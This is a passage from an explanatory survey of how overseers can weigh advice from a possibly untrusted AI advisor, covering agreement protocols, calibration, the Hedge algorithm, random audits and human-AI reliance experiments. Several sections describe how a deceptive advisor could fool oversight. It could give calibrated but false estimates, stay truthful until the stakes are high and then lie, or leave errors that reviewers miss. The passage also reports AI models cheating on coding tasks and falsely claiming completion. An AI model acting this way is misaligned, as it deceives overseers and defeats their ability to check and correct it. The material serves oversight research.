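If the two are still more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and it can rise by $\delta\varepsilon^2$ at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times. In the example with nine modules, it rises from 2/27 to 3/27 and then to 4/27. Each time it rises, the average squared error falls by the same amount, so these conversations make the estimates more accurate.

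The same argument gives a smaller bound when the overseer has less to learn. If 2 per cent of software changes are harmful, the average square can rise by at most $0.02\times0.98$, so about 20 messages are enough, compared with 1,000 under the general formula. But a tolerance of 10 points is useless in the approvals example, because the overseer should block any change with more than about a 1 per cent chance of harm. With a tolerance of half a point, the bound is about 7,800 messages per change.

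These bounds don't depend on how much each side knows, because the conversation needs to continue only while the estimates differ. The estimates can match while most of the evidence remains unshared. Suppose there are two servers, and a change is harmful exactly when it targets the one the customer doesn't use. The advisor knows which server the change targets, and the overseer knows which one the customer uses. If both servers are equally likely in each case, each side estimates a 50 per cent chance of harm. They agree at once, and exchanging more estimates won't help, although one bit identifying either server would settle the matter. Aaronson notes that when the answer is a random function of $n$ bits on each side, approximating it takes on the order of $n$ bits of communication, far more than the two sides need to agree on an estimate.

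Sending an exact estimate could take unlimited bits because it is a real number. Aaronson therefore also lets each side announce only whether its estimate is above, below or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the conversation but has no evidence. Each message then takes 2 bits, and the number of messages is of the same order as with exact estimates, though the constant in his proof, which he didn't try to improve, is 3,072. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the number of bits as on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared difference, which is consistent with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ limits the difference itself. In some cases, exchanging estimates repeatedly does take almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols is only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.

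### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

People don't talk like this. If Bob thinks useful quantum computers have a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice tells him her estimate is 90 per cent, the theory implies that Alice should expect him to move, on average, to 90. The calculations are also too hard. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect reasoners in time that doesn't depend on $n$ but grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is 262,144 even for $\varepsilon=\delta=\tfrac14$.

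*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces perfect reasoning and the shared prior with a condition that people can test against records. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the patients to whom she gives a 70 per cent chance of being sick, 70 per cent are sick. Conversation calibration requires this for each combination of her prediction and the one she has just heard. Let $T_k$ be the days on which the conversation reaches round $k$, $p^{t,k}$ the prediction made in that round on day $t$, and $y^t$ the outcome. Then for all values $v$ and $v'$,

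$$\sum_{t\in T_k}\mathbf 1[p^{t,k}=v]\;\mathbf 1[p^{t,k-1}=v']\;(p^{t,k}-y^t)=0.$$

If both sides round to the nearest 10 per cent, there are 121 combinations to check in each round. A perfect reasoner would have to be right on average after every possible conversation, and there are about 1.8 million six-message conversations.

Each day, the model and the doctor each see their own information about a new patient, and the model predicts whether the patient is sick. The doctor replies with her own prediction, and they alternate until two successive predictions differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Both then learn whether the patient was sick. If both are conversation-calibrated over a long enough period, they agree within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days. Their final predictions on those days have a lower squared error than either side's first predictions,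 and the improvement is larger when the conversation is longer. An efficient algorithm can make any existing model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but the doctor's calibration has to be assumed.

The two sides can also exchange only the actions they recommend, and stop when each considers the other's recommendation within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This takes at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ rounds, which is 100 instead of 1,000 when $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$. But payoffs in the theorem range from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 is 10 units in the approvals example. The overseer would then accept a recommendation to approve a change that she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. For a tolerance of a tenth of a unit, the bound is 10,000 rounds per change. The bound drops to roughly 100 if her first decisions are no worse than blocking everything, because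 she can then gain at most 0.98 units per change. Even so, she might exchange 100,000 one-bit messages over 1,000 changes, whereas 1,000 would be enough from an honest advisor that knew the answers.

### What conversation adds to a fixed rule

A simpler approach is to collect one calibrated prediction from each side and combine the two by a fixed rule, such as averaging. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no decisions, any deterministic rule will in some settings be less accurate than either party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

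Suppose a doctor and a model each predict whether 15 patients are sick:

| Doctor | Model | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 7 | 7 |
| 70% | 40% | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 2 | 2 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives ten patients a 70 per cent chance of being sick, and seven of them are. Each gives the other five a 40 per cent chance, and two of them are. Alone, either party would classify ten of the 15 patients correctly. The average of 70 and 40 is 55 per cent, so averaging their estimates classifies all six disputed patients as sick and gets only seven of the 15 right. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

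Calibration describes how each party performs alone, but choosing a rule for combining their predictions requires knowing how they perform together. Peng and colleagues find one exception, because a calibrated party who is completely certain is always right. A firm could therefore give one party the decision and let the other overrule it only when certain. A 95 per cent prediction isn't enough, because it may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. The result concerns the number of correct classifications. Under squared error, averaging the predictions never does worse than the less accurate party, and in the example it lowers the error from 0.22 to 0.21.

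Conversation calibration supplies some of the missing information. A doctor violates it if she still says 70 per cent after the model has said 40, because none of those patients is sick. If she learns from past outcomes what each pair of predictions means, she can classify all 15 patients correctly after one message from the model. But she could also satisfy the condition by repeating whatever the model says, in which case they would agree immediately and get ten right, as the model does alone. The benefit comes from learning how the two sets of predictions relate, and an exchange of messages doesn't guarantee that.

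### When agreement is as good as pooled evidence

*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a condition under which conversation predicts about as well as the best predictor in a chosen class that uses both sides' information. Roughly, whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one side's information alone must also improve on it. The example with two servers violates this condition because neither fact is useful without the other. The protocol also requires more than calibration from both sides, and each conversation runs for a fixed number of rounds even if the two sides agree earlier.

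*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that this condition holds only for problems that the two sides could solve with a constant number of bits. The same is true of a related condition, in which each side's information partly substitutes for the other's. In general, the payoff that agreement guarantees falls exponentially as the number of bits needed for a good decision rises. Two sides that only exchange recommendations may also send arbitrarily many bits on a problem that a short, well-chosen message would have solved.

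### Many objectives and many agents

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents, human or AI, who must agree on $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1, and every pair of agents must agree on its expected value to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. In the worst case, any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

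$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however much computing power the agents have. Going from one objective and two agents to ten objectives and five agents multiplies this figure by 62.5.

The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), uses agents who share a uniform prior and counts each pair of agents separately. An overseer who must agree with four advisors, but doesn't need them to agree with one another, has only four pairs to consider instead of ten. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people must settle on a short list. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so this conclusion depends on there being an enormous number of them, for instance one for every state of the world.

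Differences in prior beliefs may be a greater obstacle. In Nayebi's own protocol, the agents first exchange messages until they have a common prior and then use Aaronson's method. The total is at most on the order of

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a case already give about a million states. For protocols that build a common prior in this way, and in which no single message changes beliefs too abruptly, a lower bound also grows with $D$ multiplied by the initial distance between the priors. Aaronson's bound avoids this cost by assuming that the two sides start with the same prior.

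### Agreement on an error

Aaronson counts only the messages that two agents need to agree, whether or not they are right. He computes the probability of agreement from their shared prior, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy if that prior is wrong. Suppose 12 of 100 changes to configuration files are harmful, but the overseer and the advisor both believe the rate is 0.5 per cent, and neither notices anything suspicious. They agree after one message and approve all 100 changes, losing 1,200 units, when blocking them all would have lost 88.

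A calibration test would reveal this mistake, but only after the harm, and only if somebody observes the outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* assumes that both sides learn the outcome every day, but an overseer who blocks a change may never find out whether it would have been harmful.

Aumann's theorem assumes honest agents, and Nayebi leaves out adversaries on the grounds that misreporting can only make agreement harder. Calibration puts some limit on an advisor that sends deliberately false messages, like the misaligned one in Dworczak and Smolin's model. Suppose this advisor knows which 20 of the 1,000 changes are harmful. It gives all the good changes and nine of the harmful ones a 0.91 per cent chance of being harmful, and the other eleven a 100 per cent chance. Both figures are calibrated, since 9 of 989 and 11 of 11 are harmful. The lower figure is just below the level at which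 the overseer should block a change, so if she has no evidence of her own, she approves all 989 and loses 900 units.

This is only slightly better than the 980 units she would lose by blocking everything. The 900 figure assumes that every harmful change does the same damage, but the advisor can choose the nine worst. It can also keep a perfect record for months and then lie about one important decision, because the guarantee covers averages over many days and allows disagreement on a fraction $\delta$ of them.

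## Learning from past advice how far to trust it

Most of the measures so far assume that the overseer knows in advance how reliable the advisor is. Dworczak and Smolin's overseer knows the alignment probability, and the overseer in the game with lies knows how many answers may be false. An overseer who makes many similar decisions could instead try to learn this from the advisor's record. Computer scientists study this problem as prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of recommendations, however poor.

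They judge a learning method by its regret, the extra loss compared with following the best single source throughout. If the overseer follows source $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$ in decision $t$, and that source's recommendation would lose her $\ell_{t,i}$, her expected regret over $T$ decisions is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

### Following the better record

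Suppose first that one of $N$ sources never errs, but the overseer doesn't know which. In the halving algorithm, she follows the majority of the sources that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, she drops the sources that erred, which are at least half of those remaining. She therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, as *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains. With 1,000 sources, she makes at most nine mistakes.

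If every source errs sometimes, this method soon leaves her with none. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed, lowers a source's influence instead of dropping it. Each source starts with a weight of 1. The overseer picks the option with more total weight behind it, then multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and ½. If the best source makes $m$ mistakes, she makes at most

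$$2(1+\varepsilon)\,m+\frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) tracks the total weight of the sources. Each time the overseer errs, sources holding at least half the weight backed the wrong option, so the total falls to at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ times its previous value. But the total can't fall below the best source's weight, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and this limits how often she can err.

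No deterministic rule can avoid the factor of 2. Suppose one source always recommends approval and the other always recommends blocking, and an adversary who knows the overseer's rule makes each of the overseer's decisions wrong. After 1,000 decisions the overseer has made 1,000 mistakes, but the better source has made at most 500.

Choosing at random removes the factor of 2, provided that the adversary can't foresee her choices. In the Hedge algorithm, she follows each source with probability proportional to its weight $w_i$, then updates every weight by

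$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1 and $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, her regret is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, a standard result that *MetaCURL* (2024) restates.

Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 decisions with two sources, her own judgment and the advisor, and the better of the two errs 50 times. Then $\eta$ is about 0.074, and each error costs a source about 7 per cent of its weight. Her expected number of errors is at most

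$$50+\sqrt{500\ln 2}\approx 50+18.6=68.6.$$

The overseer starts out equally likely to follow the advisor or her own judgment. She follows the advisor 68 per cent of the time once it has made ten fewer errors than she has, and 98 per cent of the time once it has made 50 fewer.

The bound holds whichever source is better, even if the advisor is malicious. If her own judgment errs 50 times and the advisor 400 times, she expects fewer than 69 errors. If she doesn't know the number of decisions beforehand, she can use the changing value of $\eta$ proposed by Chernov (2010) in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, which raises the limit only to about 76.

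However, regret only measures her errors relative to those of the best single source. If both sources err 400 times, she may err 419 times. The best single source may also be a poor standard if the advisor is excellent on most changes but useless on configuration files. In that case, she can run Hedge separately for each category. With 100 configuration files and 900 other changes, the two regret bounds add up to 23.5 errors instead of 18.6, but they are now relative to the better source in each category. With 40 equal categories, the bounds would add up to about 118 errors.

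### Outcomes, stakes and survival

To update the weights, the overseer has to find out which source was right, but she often can't after blocking a change. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) describes a method that looks up only some of the outcomes. In simulations with 225 sources and 50,000 decisions, it had only slightly higher regret than a method that looked up every outcome, with far fewer lookups.

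*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a setting closer to inspections. The learner finds out the best action before $k$ of her $T$ decisions and gets no feedback on the rest. Her regret is at most on the order of $T^2\log N/k^2$, so doubling the inspections cuts the bound to a quarter. The theorem requires about 58 inspections for 1,000 decisions, slightly more than the 50 the overseer in the approvals example has time for.

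The losses also need a limit. Hazan notes that without one, an adversary could make the first loss so much larger than all the later ones that the learner never makes up for it. A higher limit weakens the guarantee. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses up to a maximum $C$, and with the best choice of $\eta$ the regret bound becomes $C\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

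In the approvals example, approving a harmful change loses 100 units. An overseer who uses Hedge to choose between blocking everything and following the advisor has a regret bound of about 1,862 units. Even if the advisor never errs, the bound only limits her loss to nearly twice the 980 units she would lose by blocking everything. With a perfect advisor, the bound falls below the loss from blocking everything only after about 3,600 changes. She may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

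Finally, the overseer has to survive her mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual guarantees allow any number of mistakes as long as the average regret per decision approaches zero. They instead treat the payoff of each decision as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply these chances. A 0.1 per cent risk per decision leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

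Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare the learner's performance only with what she could still achieve after her earlier errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a learner who has entered "Hell", where all actions are equally bad. She counts as a success under such a definition because no other action would now do better.

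Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of cases is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Both the total regret and the share of cases in which the learner asks can approach zero if the mentor's answers carry over to similar cases and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting. But the learner only becomes about as safe as the mentor, so an overseer would need a mentor other than the untrusted advisor, such as a slower and more expert reviewer.

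### Right 999 times and wrong once

Suppose an AI agent sends 1,000 requests and the advisor calls them all safe. The first 999 are harmless, and blocking a harmless request loses 1 unit. The last one deletes the firm's customer records, a loss of 50,000 units. The overseer uses Hedge to choose between following the advisor and blocking everything, and she counts every error as a loss of 1 unit.

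By the last request, blocking has been wrong 999 times and the advisor has never been wrong, so she is practically certain to approve that request. She makes about 11 errors on average, compared with one if she always followed the advisor and 999 if she blocked everything. Hedge has worked very well by number of errors, but she loses about 50,000 units, whereas blocking everything would have lost her only 999.

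She could instead set $\eta$ cautiously enough for a rare disaster, allowing for losses of up to 50,000 units, but she would then learn almost nothing from the ordinary cases. The advisor's 999 correct answers would hardly change the weights, and she would follow its advice on the last request with a probability of 50.04 per cent.

The record is also too short for these stakes. If errors are random, after 999 correct answers in a row she can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. When a wrong approval may lose 50,000 units and a needless block loses 1, she should follow the advisor only if its chance of error is below 1 in 50,000. To be equally confident of that, she would need about 150,000 correct answers in a row.

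No track record is long enough to rule out a deceptive advisor. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the advisor is aligned, and that a misaligned advisor would tell the truth until the stakes were high enough. If the stakes stay below that level for 999 questions, either kind of advisor would answer all of them correctly, so by Bayes' rule the probability is still 0.7 afterwards.

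### When the advisor's confidence agrees with the overseer's

Many advisors also report how confident they are, and an overseer can try to learn which reports to act on. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how hard this is. A person repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Each time, she has one of $|\mathcal H|$ levels of confidence that the answer is yes, and she sees the AI's confidence, which takes one of $|\mathcal B|$ levels. Afterwards she learns the right answer. Her regret is how far she falls short of the best rule that uses both levels, which is a more demanding standard than the best single source.

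For any learning method, there is a situation in which her expected regret is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\cdot|\mathcal B|\cdot T}.$$

With four levels of her own and ten from the AI, she has 40 combinations to learn about, so 1,000 patients give her an average of only 25 cases for each.

The task is easier under what Corvelo Benz and colleagues call perfect alignment. This means that if her confidence or the AI's rises and the other doesn't fall, the chance that the true answer is "yes" doesn't fall either (the term doesn't refer to the AI's aims). At each level of her own confidence, the best rule is then to decide "yes" whenever the AI's confidence is above a threshold. She can choose the threshold that would have worked best for all earlier patients about whom she felt equally confident. Each of those patients provides evidence about every possible threshold, so her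 regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,T\log T}$, however finely the AI reports its confidence. If she has few confidence levels relative to the number of decisions, the bound improves to $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

The benefit is larger when the AI reports its confidence in more detail. Ignoring constants, the first of these bounds replaces a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal B|}$ with $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is about 2.6 for 1,000 decisions. The factor $\sqrt{|\mathcal B|}$ is about 3.2 for ten levels of AI confidence and 10 for a hundred.

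Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the threshold method on records from two earlier experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 people judged which period paintings came from, whether text was sarcastic, where city photographs were taken, and whether a person's census data indicated an income above $50,000. The researchers replayed each set of records 100 times in random order and compared the threshold method with one that learns every combination separately.

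The threshold method had lower regret in all four groups of card players and in every other task except the census one, although none of the data met the condition perfectly. The largest violation (the biggest drop in the chance of "yes" when neither confidence had fallen) was between 0.06 and 0.20 in the successful cases and 0.67 in the census task. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the best threshold rule can lose because of such violations. With their scoring of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the limit is five times the largest violation, which is 0.54 per decision for the paintings and about 3.4 for the census task. The census limit is uninformative because the largest possible loss is 2.

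These results show that the records contain a pattern a learner could use. Algorithms did all the learning in the replays, so whether people would find the pattern is untested. The theory also assumes that the AI doesn't change and that the right answer becomes known whatever the person decides. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and they leave such cases to future work.

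### Errors that reviewers miss

A record is also misleading if the overseer misses some of the errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training makes this more likely. It considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe, and assumes that the agents aren't secretly working against their developers.

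Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans systematically misjudge. If developers train the agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose an advisor's 1,000 reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Developers train it on the reviewers' approval until nine tenths of the noticeable errors are gone. The reviewers now find eight errors instead of 80, but the 20 they miss remain, and their share of all errors has risen from 20 to 71 per cent. If the overseer's own judgment errs 20 times and she notices every error, Hedge will shift her trust towards the advisor, because it has only eight recorded errors, even though it actually made 28.

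Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be hard to spot for other reasons too. An agent may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Its reports may also share a hidden flaw. If ten papers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but it rises to at least 5 per cent if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false.

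In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they had thought light travelled through. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on such correction, because people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. The overseer would then lack known outcomes and survivable mistakes, both of which are needed to learn from a record.

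Bowkis and colleagues have stronger evidence that agents make errors than that reviewers will miss them. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These errors were all caught, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The number that reviewers miss is unknown, and they do not estimate it.

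### Auditing a random sample

An overseer can respond by checking a random sample of the advisor's work much more thoroughly than her ordinary review allows. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, the advisor can't foresee which ones she will check, and she catches every error in the answers she audits, the chance that $m$ audits find at least one error is $1-(1-p)^m$. For a 95 per cent chance, she needs about $3/p$ audits.

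| Share of wrong answers | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures assume a very large number of answers. If there are only 1,000 and 20 are wrong, 138 audits give her a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one wrong answer. If only one is wrong, she needs 950 audits for the same chance. The 50 inspections in the approvals example can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 6 per cent.

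Random audits are therefore good at revealing frequent errors but likely to miss a single disastrous one. If the overseer can tell in advance which decisions could be disastrous, she should check all of those and sample the rest. For example, if 40 of 1,000 requests could delete customer records and she can make 50 inspections, she can inspect all 40 and sample ten of the others.

Audits also have to reveal errors that ordinary review misses. If auditors catch only half of the errors in the answers they check, finding one at an error rate of 2 per cent takes 299 audits instead of 149. If they catch a tenth, it takes 1,497. Auditors who miss the same errors as the reviewers could check every answer and still find nothing. And if developers train the advisor on the audit results, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that the audits also miss.

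She can estimate what share of errors an audit detects by testing it on work with known errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. If the second team finds 12 of 40 hidden errors, its detection rate is about 30 per cent, and she would need 498 audits at an error rate of 2 per cent. But an agent told to hide errors may not produce the kinds that result from training on human approval, and the detection rate for those kinds could be much lower.

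## How people use advice in experiments

Most of the measures so far assume that the overseer reads every message and gives it the right weight, as the doctor with a trust region does. A useless message does such an overseer no harm because she can ignore it. In practice, people sometimes follow wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, and sometimes reject correct advice, which they call under-reliance.

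### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a real oversight task at Google DeepMind. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the researchers scored each judgment against a label from high-quality human raters. An AI rater that could search the web judged every sentence up to 50 times and gave its most common verdict. The share of runs that agreed with that verdict served as its confidence.

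The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. The 475 people who worked without help were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, better than either achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

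In that arrangement, people saw no advice because they and the AI worked on different sentences. In older experiments, people usually saw the AI's advice and then made the decision themselves. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 such studies from 2020 to 2023, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. On average, people with AI help did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI. The average loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, and all of the studies predate today's systems.

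An overseer usually consults an advisor because it knows more than she does, and these human-AI combinations did badly in that situation. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the cases where people are still better than the AI, but they use the AI's own confidence to identify those cases. An advisor that has a blind spot or lies consistently gives the same wrong answer in all 50 runs, so its confidence would be 100 per cent and the sentence would never be shown to a person.

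### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain's team compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the statistically significant effects of six of these forms of help on the 280 hard sentences.

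| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | none | none | none |
| Search results and selected quotations | better | none | better |
| The AI's verdict | better | none | none |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse | none |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | better | worse | none |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | none | none | none |

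Search results with quotations raised raters' average accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent, even though the AI that collected the evidence was less accurate than the raters on the same sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the quotations did no worse than those without help.

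Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at 86 per cent, but they lost the advantage when it was wrong. The net effect depends on how often the AI is right. A gain of about 15 percentage points on the 60.5 per cent of sentences it judged correctly is cancelled by a loss of about 22 points on the rest. If the AI were right 87.7 per cent of the time, as it was on the full set, no loss on the rest could cancel the same gain. Help that seems to work very well on ordinary cases may therefore be of no use on the hard cases that people are there to decide.

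In a follow-up, 264 people rated the hard sentences with the help of quotations. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. But the 89.3 per cent came from the first wave of ratings, and raters from the same pool had more practice by the follow-up. In a third wave, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1 per cent. Quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than having no help. Combining human and AI verdicts in the same way still reached 90.3 per cent, so practice may account for much of the earlier improvement.

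### Judges, debate and confirmation bias

The theory of debate assumes a judge who can recognise an error when a debater points it out. Experiments with human judges have mostly used looser arguments about ordinary questions. In studies from 2023 and 2024, judges who read a debate chose the right answer more often than judges who heard from a single advisor that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

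A judge who always believes an advisor assigned a side at random is right only half the time, so that baseline is easy to exceed. If the advisor chooses its own side and is right on 75 per cent of questions, a judge who always believes it also scores 75 per cent. A judge who scores 70 per cent after a debate therefore does better than the first baseline but worse than the second. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who simply consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

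In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions and could talk to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also read short AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time. The 73 per cent isn't significantly different from the model's own score, so the arguments may have reduced the harm of talking to the model, but they didn't give people an advantage over accepting its answer.

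The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how confident they were in each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, or 16 hours in all. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

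The people with the guidance were right on 73 per cent of questions and the others on 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent, so even after their research, neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, the participants were on average more confident in its answer after the research than before it. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so they had some ability to tell its correct answers from its errors.

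Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is good evidence that the AI is right only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and a search never casts doubt on a right answer. Finding nothing then raises the chance that the AI is right to 94 per cent if a search exposes 80 per cent of wrong answers, but to only 77 per cent if it exposes 10 per cent of them. The participants had little training in these subjects, and experts thought that only 39 per cent of the AI's suggested research questions would have helped a non-expert find its mistakes.

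Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and co-authors found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 when the answer was wrong. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

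This strategy can succeed without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 60 right. The model gets 75 right, including 15 of her 20. If she answers those 20 herself and accepts the model's answers to the others, she gets 80. Once a better model also gets all 20 right, she adds nothing, and she is no better at noticing its errors.

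These experiments tested short arguments and simple guidance with non-expert judges, so they don't refute the results on cross-examination, in which a debater narrows the dispute to one step that the judge can check. But they show that a judge may find it hard to set aside an answer she has already seen. In practice, an overseer will often know what the advisor recommends before she checks it.

### Persuasion and longer messages

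The judge's task becomes harder if AI systems are also better than people at changing minds, for example if an AI system could raise more money for a charity than a professional fundraiser.

This would show that the system can change what people do with their own money, and it could use that ability to promote false recommendations as well as true ones. It wouldn't show that people decide worse after talking to the system, because a donation has no right answer.

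An extra paragraph of advice may contain useful facts, but it also gives the advisor another chance to persuade a reader who can't fully disregard what she reads. Jain and colleagues' results are a small example of this difference. Raters benefited from quotations they could judge for themselves, but lost that benefit when the AI's reasoning and verdicts were included.

In the approvals example, if a persuasive advisor talks the overseer into approving ten of the 20 harmful changes, she loses 1,000 units on those alone, more than she would lose by blocking everything. So the length of the advisor's explanations is a poor measure of how much they help her, and she can't assume that asking for more detail is safe.

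### Advice only when it is likely to help

If some advice does harm, an advisor might do better to give advice less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 people recruited online. Each person read descriptions of 50 real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to violate the terms of their pretrial release. The researchers knew which defendants had done so. After giving a first estimate, participants might see an algorithm's estimate and could then change their own.

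In one group, a second algorithm decided when to show the estimate. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify cases where the first algorithm's estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's. It showed the estimate in 37 per cent of cases. The table compares this group with the others. The first score is one minus the average squared error and the second is one minus the average error, so higher is better for both.

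| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Squared-error score | Plain-error score | Share of differing estimates that people adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
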